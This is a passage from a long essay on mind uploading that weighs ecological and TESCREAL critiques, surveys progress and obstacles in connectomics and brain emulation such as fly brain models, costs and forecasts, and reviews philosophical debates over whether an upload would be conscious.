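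In their response, *The microbiome and the human*, Rees and colleagues concede that microbes differ in importance and that a person and their microbes need not be one evolutionary unit. But they insist that the functions of the brain and some microbes are partly integrated, which makes it hard to maintain a sharp line between humans and nature. This is a good argument against the view that the mind is independent of biology. It is less damaging to an advocate of uploading, who can agree that a mind is a natural process and ask which parts of that process a copy would need.

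Evidence from animals suggests that microbes shape minds without being necessary for them. Mice raised without microbes have lower levels of two proteins associated with the brain's ability to change, one of which, BDNF, helps neurons grow and survive. Researchers cited by Gilbert and colleagues concluded that gut microbes affect how the brain develops, including how it controls movement and anxiety. *Holobionts and their hologenomes* also notes harm to the nervous system in animals that live without microbes. But mice without microbes still live, move about, react to threats and explore their cages. If microbes were indispensable parts of a mind, these mice shouldn't have minds.

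In humans the effect is less certain. *The Microbiota in the Diagnosis and Treatment of Autism Spectrum Disorder*, a recent review, reports that nobody has established that gut microbes change human behaviour, and that researchers often fail to reproduce reported correlations. Some trials that transferred gut microbes to autistic people reported improvements in behaviour. However, *Autism Spectrum Disorder* describes the effects as apparently temporary, and the participants knew what treatment they were getting, which can itself produce an improvement. Autism can also change the gut microbes, because autistic people often eat a restricted diet and diet affects the microbes.

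If microbes affect the brain mainly while it is growing, their effects are already present in an adult brain, and an accurate scan would copy them. If they affect it from day to day, through the vagus nerve or chemicals in the blood, an emulation would need those signals as inputs, along with the hormones it already needs. A strong course of antibiotics kills many gut bacteria within days, and patients may feel ill, but their families still recognize them as the same people. The biology therefore gives engineers more to model, but it doesn't show that a mind must always live among other organisms.

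Living people depend on the rest of nature more intimately than most of them realise. Nobody currently has an alternative to a living body, so this dependence is a strong reason to protect ecosystems whatever happens to uploading.

### Promised futures and present damage

Other critics focus less on what a person is than on how promises of a technological paradise affect people now. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism is an early libertarian form of transhumanism, and longtermism is the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks. In a 2024 paper, introduced in *The TESCREAL Bundle* on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they argue that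 these movements motivate much of the drive to build AGI and that the movements' values descend from twentieth-century eugenics.

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the harms that Gebru and Torres describe in their paper of the same title. Nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody has defined what it is for. Training such systems uses a great deal of energy and material, and the environmental damage falls mostly on poor and marginalised people. Gebru and Torres say the race to AGI harms these groups "while depleting resources from these same groups". Companies can present themselves as guardians against a future catastrophe and avoid answering for the present damage.

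Gebru also studies the badly paid workers, many in the Global South, on whom AI companies depend. She told Time that many people want to imagine "that there are no humans involved". Plumwood would have recognised this as treating necessary work as background.

The astrophysicist and journalist Adam Becker makes a related case in *More Everything Forever* (2025). In his account, belief in technological salvation is attractive because it reduces every problem to one that technology can solve, promises endless growth and therefore profit, and offers escape from all limits, including death. Becker argues that much of the promised future is physically implausible. He points out that even after the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, Earth was a better place to live than Mars is. He thinks the vision still does harm, because it gives billionaires a reason to dismiss problems such as climate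 change as temporary.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has reasoned in roughly this way. He told a conference in Washington in 2024 that the world was not going to meet its climate goals anyway, and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back. That was an argument for accepting more pollution now in the hope of a solution later. The bet could pay off, but if it fails, most of the people who suffer will never have agreed to it.

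One remark by a former executive doesn't show what drives an industry. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* notes that "AGI" became central to companies' marketing, which suggests profit as a simpler motive. A company that expects to make money from powerful AI would want to build it even if nobody there had heard of cosmism. Ideology may still affect which dangers its staff take seriously and which harms they ignore. Similarly, the link to eugenics is a reason to look for contempt towards disabled or poorer people in today's plans, but evidence of that contempt has to come from the plans themselves.

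### Whether a promised future excuses neglect

Advocates of uploading can reply that people can hope for the distant future and still care for the present, just as doctors can treat patients today while supporting research that will help only their patients' grandchildren. Uploading also can't happen if civilisation collapses first, so anyone who looks forward to it has an extra reason to want a stable climate.

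That reply is correct as a matter of logic, but it leaves out how some longtermists do the sums. Suppose the future could contain 10³⁰ uploads, and some action raises the chance of that future by one part in 10²⁰. The expected gain is

10³⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10¹⁰ lives,

which is more than the number of people now alive. By this reasoning almost any present harm could be worth accepting for a tiny improvement in the odds. The conclusion follows only if a possible life counts as much as an actual one, if it is right to add such lives up, and if no one has rights that a large enough total can override. Many people who care about the far future reject at least one of these assumptions. Bostrom, who did much to popularise such calculations, concluded in 2003 that they favour making the future safer over reaching it sooner.

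Critics also tend to group people who disagree. Besides the divisions over uploading and politics, Thomas notes that some transhumanists expect an intelligence explosion while others think AI will remain a tool. The progressive wing, whose best-known member is James Hughes, wants similar things from technology to Gebru and Torres. Gebru and Torres accept that many people working towards AGI don't hold TESCREAL views. Their label is more useful for tracing shared funding and ideas than for predicting what any one person believes, and an argument against one member of the group may not apply to the rest.

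### Whether uploads would spare the living world

The most direct reply to the ecological critics is that uploads might be good for nature. Farming occupies close to half of the world's habitable land, and uploads would need no farmland. They would not catch fish, fell trees for houses or drive on roads. If most people uploaded, forests and grasslands could spread over land that now grows food. Uploads would still need electricity and machines, so the size of the benefit depends on how much energy and material they would use.

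The total environmental damage also depends on how many uploads there are. If each upload did a hundredth of the damage a person does, but there were a thousand times as many uploads as people now, they would do ten times the damage people do now. Since copying an upload is much easier than raising a child, only a decision to limit copying would keep the numbers down.

The same saving could count against people who keep their bodies. *AIs are not people* (Belrose, 2026) quotes an argument by Carl Shulman and Bostrom that if the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds going for a year, there would be a powerful case for favouring the digital minds in a time of scarcity. Belrose, a former AI researcher, warns that replacing people would then look "environmentally friendly". Shulman and Bostrom also find the conclusion unpalatable, but they think a mind's moral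 status doesn't depend on what it runs on. Belrose avoids the conclusion by denying that AI can be conscious. Someone who accepts conscious uploads could instead avoid it by holding that people already alive have a claim on the resources they need.

Abundance without uploading might also spare nature. *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* (2015) argues that people should concentrate farming, energy production and housing on less land, so that more can return to the wild. Farmers who double their yields can feed the same number of people from half the land. But if higher yields also make farming more profitable, farmers may clear more land. Which effect is larger depends on the crop, the market and whether laws protect the forest.

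The ecomodernists accept that usefulness alone won't save much wilderness, because people could probably survive and prosper with far less of it than exists today. The case for keeping more rests largely on spiritual and aesthetic reasons. Technology can make it cheaper to leave a forest standing, but people still have to want to keep it.

### Whether nature matters in itself

At this point the dispute moves from facts to values. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man on earth, who spends his final days destroying every living thing he can reach. No human will ever miss what he destroys. Routley thought the man plainly does wrong, and concluded that living things matter apart from their use to people.

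Uploading makes the example less fanciful. Imagine that everyone has uploaded, their computers run in space, and they will never need the earth again. They could leave it alone or take it apart for building material. Many people would feel that taking it apart was wrong, partly because animals have experiences of their own, which matter even if no upload has any use for the animals. To test whether nature has value apart from minds, suppose the planet has only plants and microbes. Someone who still objects to taking it apart believes that life has value without anyone to experience it.

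The feeling could have other sources. People may be judging the character of anyone who would destroy a living planet for convenience. They may also be relying on instincts that formed in a world where destroying nature nearly always hurts someone. Each explanation gives a reason not to treat the feeling as decisive, though neither proves it is mistaken.

Some transhumanists draw the opposite conclusion. David Pearce, whom Thomas quotes, believes that only advanced technology can "eradicate suffering from the world", including that of wild animals. Most young fish and insects die soon after hatching, and prey often die in agony. Anyone who cares only about experience may think that wild nature needs extensive repair. Plumwood, who had nearly been eaten herself, thought people should accept their place in the food chain and respect the animals that might eat them. Measuring suffering would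 not settle her disagreement with Pearce, because they could agree about how much the animals suffer and still disagree about whether to intervene.

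## Whether a human brain can be scanned and run on a computer

No one has yet convincingly emulated the brain of any animal, not even the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. But researchers have made rapid progress on several parts of the task, and their work on the fruit fly shows which ones.

Scanning a human brain and running it on a computer involves seven steps. Researchers have to record activity in the living brain, preserve and slice it after death, image the slices, trace each neuron through the images, work out how each neuron behaves, run the resulting model, and connect the model to a body.

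### Recording a living brain

A wiring diagram doesn't show what neurons do, so Zanichelli and colleagues want recordings from the living brain too. Researchers can use recordings to help set model values that can't be determined from the wiring, and later to check the model. As of 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal at once while detecting every spike, the brief electrical pulse with which most neurons signal. The closest attempts covered about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in *C. elegans*, and neither reliably detected single spikes.

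Electrodes can time spikes to the millisecond, but they usually reach only a few hundred to a few thousand neurons, and they damage the tissue they pass through. Researchers can instead engineer animals whose neurons glow when active and film the glow through a microscope. They have recorded about a million neurons in a mouse this way. However, whole-brain films typically capture only 1 to 30 images a second, while some fly neurons fire more than 200 times a second.

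Small animals are not always easier to record. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, according to Schons, and a fly's brain is full of air tubes that scatter light. For a human brain, the main problem is scale. Measuring each neuron 200 times a second would produce

86 billion × 200 = 17.2 trillion measurements a second.

The best optical recordings measure a million neurons 20 times a second, which gives 20 million measurements per second. They also require surgery and genetic modification, which few healthy people would accept. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Anyone trying to upload a person will therefore have to infer most of what the neurons do from dead tissue.

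### Turning dead tissue into a wiring diagram

Dead tissue doesn't move, and once researchers have fixed it chemically, they can take years to image it. They cut it into slices and image them with electron microscopes at about 10 nanometres per pixel, which is fine enough to see synapses. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two, so people check the result.

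In a newer method, expansion microscopy, researchers soak the tissue in a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies. The polymer swells and pulls the tissue apart evenly. An ordinary light microscope can't separate objects less than about 200 nanometres apart, but if the tissue has swollen twentyfold, that distance corresponds to 10 nanometres in the original brain. Researchers can also stain particular proteins in different colours, whereas electron microscopes produce only grey images.

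Checking is the slowest part. Schons says that a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to check and a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, the 70 million neurons in a mouse's brain would take 2.8 billion hours, or about 1.4 million working years. Google trained its PATHFINDER program on thousands of corrected neurons to recognize what a real one looks like. The program reduces the checking time about eightyfold, which would still leave some 17,500 working years.

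Schons nevertheless thinks a mouse brain could be mapped in five years for $100 million. That budget couldn't pay for 17,500 years of skilled work, so his estimate depends on removing nearly all of the remaining checking. A technique from the non-profit E11 Bio might make this possible. It gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, which works like a barcode and lets software match the pieces of a neuron by colour.

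Costs have already fallen a long way. The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent work on larval zebrafish cost about $100. At that price, a human connectome would cost

86 billion × $100 = $8.6 trillion,

and human neurons are much larger and more branched than a young fish's. To map a human brain for about a billion dollars, researchers would have to bring the price down to one cent per neuron.

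The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged in enough detail to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, roughly a millionth of the whole. It contains about 16,000 identified cells, and people had fully checked only 104 of its neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. Images of a whole human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or at least two billion one-terabyte drives. The best compression methods shrink such data by a factor of up to 128, which would reduce the total to about 16 million drives.

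These figures give no reason to think that mapping a human connectome is physically impossible. Unlike recording from living brains, imaging dead tissue has no obvious limit except time and money, and it is coming to require less of both.

### What the wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome is, in effect, a large table of numbers. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) explains that the entry A_ij gives the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. It may also have a plus or minus sign to show whether neuron j excites or inhibits neuron i. The table doesn't give the strength of each synapse, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how readily each neuron fires.

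Electron microscope images show little about which receptors a synapse has, which ion channels (pores that let electric charge through) are in a neuron's membrane, or hormones and neuromodulation. Because a connectome records one moment, it also doesn't show the rules by which synapses change as an animal learns.

Critics of emulation often point out that biologists have had the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans since 1986 but still can't fully reproduce its behaviour. Schons replies that they lack the recordings needed to set a model's values, because nobody has recorded more than about half of the worm's neurons at once. This explanation is reasonable, but it's worrying for human uploading, where recordings will be much scarcer.

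Researchers hope to get around the problem by studying small animals in which they can measure both neural activity and wiring. If they can learn to predict how a neuron behaves from its shape, connections and proteins, they could apply the same rules to a brain they have only scanned. Groups at Harvard, Janelia and Google have recorded the activity of some 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish, then scanned its brain. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Schons calls inferring a neuron's behavior from a scan speculative and "surprisingly underexplored". Human uploading probably depends on this step more than on any other.

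### A fly's brain in a computer

Flies are a favourable case for scanning a brain and running it on a computer. Mineault points out that fly brains are all wired much alike, and that the wiring explains more of what the brain does than it does in a mammal's cortex, where learning matters more.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tested how much the wiring could explain by itself. They modelled more than 127,000 neurons and gave every one the same simple properties. The voltage v of each neuron follows the rule

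T × dv/dt = g − (v − v_rest),

where g is the effect of recent signals from other neurons, v_rest is a resting voltage of −52 millivolts and T is 20 milliseconds. Without input, the voltage drifts back to rest. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and signals to every neuron it connects to. The strength of each signal is the number of synapses multiplied by a constant, which was the only value the team adjusted.

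The team then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched which others fired. Activity spread to the motor neurons that extend a fly's proboscis to eat. With the real wiring, the sugar neurons activated the main motor neuron in every run. When the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, this happened in only 1 of 100 runs, which is good evidence that the response depended on the fly's own wiring.

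Of the model's 164 predictions that the team could test in real flies, 91 percent agreed with the experiments. The predictions were about such things as whether a neuron responds to a taste, or whether switching it on makes the fly extend its proboscis. The 91 percent doesn't measure how much of a fly's behaviour the model can reproduce.

The figure also includes many easy cases. In one experiment, the team used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in live flies. The model had predicted that 11 types would extend the proboscis, and 10 of them did. It had predicted no effect for the other 95, but 4 of those did cause extension. The model was right about 101 of the 106, or 95 percent, but someone who guessed "no effect" every time would have been right about 92, or 87 percent. Without this experiment, the model's overall accuracy is 84 percent.

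The model's success with one little-understood group of taste neurons was more impressive than these percentages. Earlier research had suggested that these neurons attract flies to slightly salty food, but the model predicted that they would discourage a fly from extending its proboscis, though not enough to stop it when the food was very sweet. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

Some of the model's errors arise because its neurons stay silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a neuron that has no input changes nothing. In a real brain, many neurons are already active, and inhibiting them can have large effects. The model also leaves out hunger, learning and signals that travel outside synapses. Shiu and colleagues mention recordings from worms in which wiring alone did not predict well how activity would spread, apparently because of such signals.

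In March 2026, Wissner-Gross's company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and its video quickly attracted attention. In the video, a virtual fly follows a taste towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company joined Shiu's brain model to an existing model of a fly's body with 87 joints. Shiu now works at Eon.

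The virtual fly works in a loop. Contact with sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model, which runs for 15 milliseconds. The program then reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body and uses it to set such things as the fly's speed and direction. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, its sensory input changes, and the loop repeats.

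A real fly has more than a thousand of these command neurons, and Eon uses only a handful. Its engineers chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. Nothing in the brain model changes with experience, so the simulated fly can't learn. Developers had already trained the programs that coordinate its legs to imitate real flies, so the brain model can trigger a turn without specifying how each leg should move. The simulated fly also has eyes, but Eon calls their contribution somewhat "decorative", because what the fly sees barely affects what it does.

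Eon acknowledges most of these limits. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu said that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. It doesn't emulate a fly by the 2008 roadmap's definitions, because much of what produces its movement works differently than in a real fly. It does show that people can connect a brain model to a body in a continuous loop, which any upload with a body would need.

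### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* that a lifelike virtual animal can be misleading. They used the connectome of *C. elegans*, a legless worm, to make a virtual fly walk.

Random connections carried signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. An artificial neural network read the worm's motor neurons and controlled 42 actuators in the fly's legs. The team trained only this network, by rewarding it when the legs moved like those of real flies. The fly soon walked realistically, although a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons.

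The worm's brain contributed little more than varied signals, which the trained network learned to turn into steps. Brunton and colleagues think that a randomly connected network would have worked as well, though they didn't test one. A reviewer pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the network may have used a real rhythm from the worm's brain. Another suspected that it would be harder to get non-rhythmic behaviour, such as navigating by sight, from the worm's brain.

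Neither objection weakens the main result, that convincing behaviour is poor evidence of a faithful copy. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, told The Transmitter that a random network connected to Eon's virtual body might also walk. The magazine reported that Eon had joined the parts of its system by the same kind of training that Brunton used, but Eon says it chose the links by hand and trained only the controllers. On either account, the walking is weak evidence about the brain model. Shiu's taste experiments are better evidence, because they tested particular neurons and nobody had trained the model to produce the right results.

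The same test could separate a real upload from an imitation. Researchers would make the same change in the copy and the original, then check whether both responded the same way. They can do this with flies, because they can breed thousands of similar ones, but they couldn't do it with a person whose brain the scan had destroyed.

In September 2026, a large consortium published a single connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect counterpart of a spinal cord. This map could make the next virtual flies more realistic. Januszewski and Jain (2026) count more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections in *A connectomics milestone*. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* by MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that helped lead the work.

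The nerve cord matters because Eon had to use trained controllers in its place. Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* describes another map of a fly's brain and nerve cord, published in June. The researchers who made the map found that local circuits near the relevant body parts control many behaviours. Modellers can now try to replace some of the trained controllers with the fly's own circuits.

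The new map also led to a craze in which people used the fly's brain to play video games and trade cryptocurrency. Mineault examined the code he could find and found that many of the demonstrations relied on a flexible trained program attached to the connectome. The creator of one that played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* said it could play only the one track it had learned. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly.

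### Copying a particular person

A computer has already run a network with as many neurons as a human brain. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2024) simulated the human brain using magnetic resonance imaging, which can show the main pathways between regions but not individual neurons. According to Schons, the team estimated the connections of 86 billion neurons from a scan of one member's brain. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, between a tenth and a fifth of the real number. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took ten hours on 14,000 graphics chips.

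This shows that size is no longer the main obstacle. The model has the right number of neurons, but the connections between them are largely guesses, so it can't contain the researcher's memories.

A 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang at Warwick bases a scale for judging "digital twins" on this point. Digital twins are models of one living person's brain that researchers keep updating with new measurements. According to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, the scale ranks a model by how detailed, complete and up to date its measurements are, rather than by its number of neurons. The review recommends combining detailed images of small regions, statistics about cell types, and a scan of the whole living brain.

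A twin like this might help doctors predict how a patient will respond to treatment. It wouldn't be enough for someone who wants to survive as an upload, because its makers would fill in missing details with averages from typical neurons, and those averages can't supply the particular synapses that make one person's memories different from another's.

### Whether memories survive in a preserved brain

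People who expect to die before uploading exists could have their brains preserved in the hope that someone will scan them later. In aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, technicians fix the brain chemically before cooling it for long-term storage. Researchers have shown that the method preserves the connectome in animals, and they expect it to keep most proteins and other large molecules in place. But all brain activity stops, and the electrical and chemical differences across cell membranes disappear.

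Surgery on deeply cooled patients suggests that people can keep their memories through a pause in brain activity. *Structural brain preservation* adds that avalanche victims have recovered after long periods without blood flow to the brain, and that frozen worms can keep signs of long-term memory after thawing. Very recent memories are probably less likely to survive. In all these cases the original tissue started working again, so they don't show that a scanner could find the memories.

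*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists about how the brain stores memories, and 230 finished the survey. While 70.5 percent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in the strengths of those connections, respondents did not agree on which physical details a scan would have to record. The paper compares this to knowing that genes are made of DNA without knowing how DNA encodes proteins.

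Respondents then estimated the chance that a successfully preserved brain could ever yield an emulation with the original's long-term memories. The median answer was 40 percent, rising to 62 percent if researchers had also recorded detailed activity from the same brain before death. A related question asked whether a preserved brain would keep enough information to decode at least some memories. Those answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent, so the median of about 40 percent reflects disagreement among respondents more than a shared belief that the odds are close to even.

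The sample is also weak. Of those the team reached, only 12 percent of the memory specialists and 7 percent of the other neuroscientists replied. The invitation didn't mention preservation or emulation, so it was less likely to attract enthusiasts, but people who found the questions absurd could have quit the survey. The survey also assumed perfect preservation, but in an ordinary death the brain may go without blood for hours before anyone can preserve it, and cells and synapses may decay in that time.

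### How much computing a brain would need

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to run a human brain at its normal speed for each of several levels of detail. If a model divides the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ small compartments, spends 1,000 operations on each one at every step, and takes 10,000 steps a second, it needs

10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²² operations a second.

The roadmap's other estimates range from 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³. It also forecast when a $1 million computer could manage each level. The date was earlier if prices fell as fast as they had for supercomputers, and later if they fell only as fast as they had for ordinary computers.

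| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Forecast made in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008–2023 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| Voltages and ion channels within each neuron | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| The same, plus neurotransmitters and products of metabolism | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

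The three middle levels, which the 2007 workshop favoured, differ by up to a factor of ten million in the computing power they require, so nobody can say how large a computer an upload needs until neuroscientists know how much detail matters. A project with a billion dollars could start more than a decade earlier than the dates in the table.

Schons estimates that the simplest kind of human brain model would need about 10¹⁹ operations a second, ten times the 2008 figure for spiking neurons, and about 20,000 graphics chips. The chips would spend most of their time waiting for data, because neurons all over the brain constantly signal to one another and each signal has to travel between chips. Computing power could still be a serious obstacle if the model has to include molecules. At the level of spiking neurons, the missing biological data is a bigger obstacle. The electricity bill would be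 large at any level.

### When it might happen, and whether AI will come first

Forecasts for the first emulations differ by decades.

| Forecast | Small animal | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median in the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 2045 (worm) | 2065 | 2125 |
| Median years for a 10 and a 90 percent chance | 2035 and 2055 | 2045 and 2095 | 2075 and 2200 |
| Schons, on optimistic assumptions | About 2029–2034 (fly or young fish) | 2030s | Late 2040s |

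The forecasts differ partly because they predict different things. The survey defined an emulation as a copy whose behaviour nobody could tell apart from the original's, while Schons's date is for a generic human emulation rather than an upload of a particular person. He says his date could be 20 to 50 years too early and the cost could be ten times his estimate of tens of billions of dollars.

Progress so far gives reason for caution. Sandberg and Bostrom thought in 2008 that scientists could already try to emulate an invertebrate. Eighteen years later, the best models of worms and flies reproduce only a few behaviours. They also thought that a human emulation should be possible before mid-century if a model of the brain's electrical activity was enough, but they based that date on computing power, which has turned out not to be the main problem.

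Even Schons's optimistic date is later than when Kurzweil and the heads of AI companies expect AI to match or surpass people. Unless AI progress slows sharply, advanced AI will probably come first. It could then speed up the work on brains, as simpler AI already has. Programs now do most of the neuron tracing that people once did by hand, and Google recently made its program faster and more accurate by training it on artificial neurons as well as real ones.

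Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much. Tissue takes time to fix, swell and absorb stains, and much of the skill involved comes from years in a laboratory. Suppose that laboratory work makes up 40 percent of a forty-year project and analysis makes up the rest. Even if AI did all the analysis instantly, the laboratory work would still take sixteen years. But AI might shorten that work too, by inventing quicker methods or using robots to run many experiments at once.

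The neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 gave a median date for a human emulation that was about a century away. The most optimistic version of Amodei's forecast, a century of progress in biology within a decade, would be barely enough to achieve one.

AI can't restore information that is no longer in the tissue. If a preserved brain has lost the details that stored a memory, a more intelligent program could only guess at them. Like the language model trained on a diary, it could fill the gaps with convincing inventions, and friends might still recognise the upload. Brunton's fly is a simple case of the same problem, because a powerful training method got it to walk with a brain that had nothing to do with flies. The better AI becomes at filling gaps, the harder it will be to tell from an upload's behaviour how much of the person the scan captured.

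## Whether an uploaded mind would be conscious

An uploaded mind might not be conscious even if the scan missed nothing and the model were perfect. A computer could run someone's brain and connect it to a real or simulated body. The upload could then recognise old friends, laugh at the usual jokes and say how glad it is that the operation went well, without feeling anything.

The relevant sense of "conscious" comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel: a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. It probably feels like something to be a bat and like nothing to be a stone. Chalmers thinks that if all that remained of him were an upload without experiences, he would arguably not exist.

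An emulation has a better claim to consciousness than a language model. A language model can learn to talk about pain from what people have written about it, so its complaints are weak evidence that it feels pain. An emulation would complain because it was running a copy of the process that would have made the original person complain. Sceptics also point out that language models lack the brain's feedback loops and have no body to regulate, but an accurate emulation would simulate both the feedback loops and a body. The remaining dispute is whether running the process on a computer is enough. Functionalists believe it is, because they think consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever the parts are made of.

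### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers defends functionalism with a thought experiment about gradual uploading, which he also uses in a separate argument about survival. It goes like this:

1. A surgeon replaces one neuron with a device that responds to every input exactly as the neuron would have.
2. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so the person behaves just as they would have without the operation.
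3. The surgeon repeats this until no neurons are left. The person says throughout that they are conscious.
4. Since the person was conscious at the start, their consciousness must have vanished suddenly, faded gradually or stayed.

Suppose consciousness vanished when the surgeon replaced the fifty-billionth neuron. The surgeon could instead replace that neuron in ten stages. Consciousness would then either fade over those stages or vanish at one of them, and the surgeon could divide that stage too. If it never faded, a person's whole experience would eventually have to depend on one tiny part of a cell. That is hard to believe, since people lose brain cells all the time without losing consciousness. Nature does have sharp thresholds, as when water freezes, but freezing changes how water behaves, whereas here nothing but consciousness would change.

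If consciousness faded, a sunset might look grey to the patient halfway through, but she would still describe its reds and oranges in detail and believe that she saw as well as ever. She wouldn't be ill or confused, since every part of her brain would be doing its job. Chalmers finds it implausible that a conscious person could be so badly wrong about her own experience, so he concludes that consciousness would stay.

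He extends the argument to show that an upload's experiences would also be the same as the original's. If a silicon copy of the visual system produced an experience of blue where the neurons had produced red, a surgeon could install both, with a switch between them. Flicking the switch while the patient looked at a tomato would change the colour she experienced, yet she would notice nothing, because both systems send the same signals to the rest of her brain.

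Critics can resist the argument by accepting that consciousness would fade. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth cites the philosopher Ned Block's complaint that the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. If consciousness depends on living tissue, then replacing the tissue would change it, and the patient might not notice, because experience can change without the person being aware of the change. John Danaher, who reviewed the debate for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, leans towards functionalism but suspects that Chalmers assumes it when he rules out fading.

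People can be wrong about their own experience. Patients with Anton's syndrome, a rare result of brain damage, are blind but insist that they can see. They also walk into furniture and describe things that aren't there. Their mistake comes from a malfunctioning brain, which the patient in the thought experiment doesn't have. Fading is therefore stranger than any known disorder, but someone with independent reasons to think that consciousness needs living cells can accept that.

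Other critics deny that anyone could make the replacement parts. Seth gives the example of nitric oxide. This signalling chemical passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to stop harmful by-products of their metabolism from building up. Seth's essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* concludes that a perfect silicon replacement would need a silicon metabolism, and that the argument "fails at its first hurdle".

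This is a serious problem for a brain that is half silicon and half tissue, because the devices have to deal with real chemicals. A complete emulation avoids it by modeling the nitric oxide and the by-products too. If Seth is right, Chalmers loses his argument for conscious uploads, but that doesn't show that uploads would be unconscious.

### What a simulated storm lacks

The philosopher John Searle made the best-known objection in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He asked why anyone should expect a computer simulation of a mind to have a mind, when nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to get them wet. In Searle's view, brains produce minds through their particular causal powers, while a program only specifies how to manipulate symbols, which mean something only to the people who interpret them.

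Searle argued that emulating a brain would not be enough to produce understanding. He imagined a man operating a system of water pipes, with one valve for each synapse in the brain of a Chinese speaker. The man follows instructions about which valves to open, and correct answers in Chinese come out at the end. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese, although the system copied every firing in the speaker's brain. He later made a similar case about consciousness. A functionalist can answer that no single neuron understands Chinese either, so the man's ignorance proves nothing about the whole system, but many people still find it incredible that a system of pipes could feel pain.

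Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who trained as a biologist, doubts that an emulation of a brain would be conscious, though he doesn't claim to have proved it impossible. In a debate quoted in *consciousness is not like photosynthesis* (2013), he says that you can simulate every chemical reaction in a leaf, but "the one thing you're not going to get out of the simulation is sugar". His 2014 reply to Chalmers adds that nobody knows what a working copy of a brain would have to include. Neurons grow, form synapses, and release and respond to chemicals, which most materials can't do. Pigliucci thinks that only experiments could show whether silicon neurons would function as well as real ones.

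Danaher discusses this reply in a second article for IEET and agrees with Pigliucci about how little we know. Engineers can build an artificial heart because they can see from the outside everything a heart has to do. They can't check in the same way whether an artificial brain produces experience.

Chalmers answers the storm and leaf examples by distinguishing properties that depend on what a thing is made of, which a simulation lacks, from properties that depend only on how its parts are organised, which a good enough simulation shares. A simulated storm isn't wet, but a simulated computer is a computer, and a commenter in the online discussion *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really does add. The examples therefore don't settle whether a simulated brain would be conscious, because that depends on whether consciousness is more like wetness or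 addition.

Seth agrees that this is the question, and thinks advocates of uploading have trouble answering it. He reasons that if consciousness were a matter of computation, a simple model of the brain's networks should be enough. People who insist on an extremely detailed model seem to admit that something besides computation matters, and in that case they are no more likely to exist inside the model than a hailstorm is to arise inside a weather forecaster's computer. But someone might want the detail only to get the computation right. One wrong line of code may make a chess program play badly, though that doesn't show that chess is more than computation.

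### Whether only living things can be conscious

Seth holds a form of biological naturalism. He thinks only living things can probably be conscious, though not necessarily all of them. His argument starts from the theory that what we perceive is the brain's best guess about what is causing the signals from our senses. The brain makes similar guesses about the inside of the body, including heart rate and blood oxygen, and uses them to keep the body alive. Seth thinks moods and emotions are experiences of this kind, which would explain why they feel good or bad in a way that the sight of a coffee cup does not.

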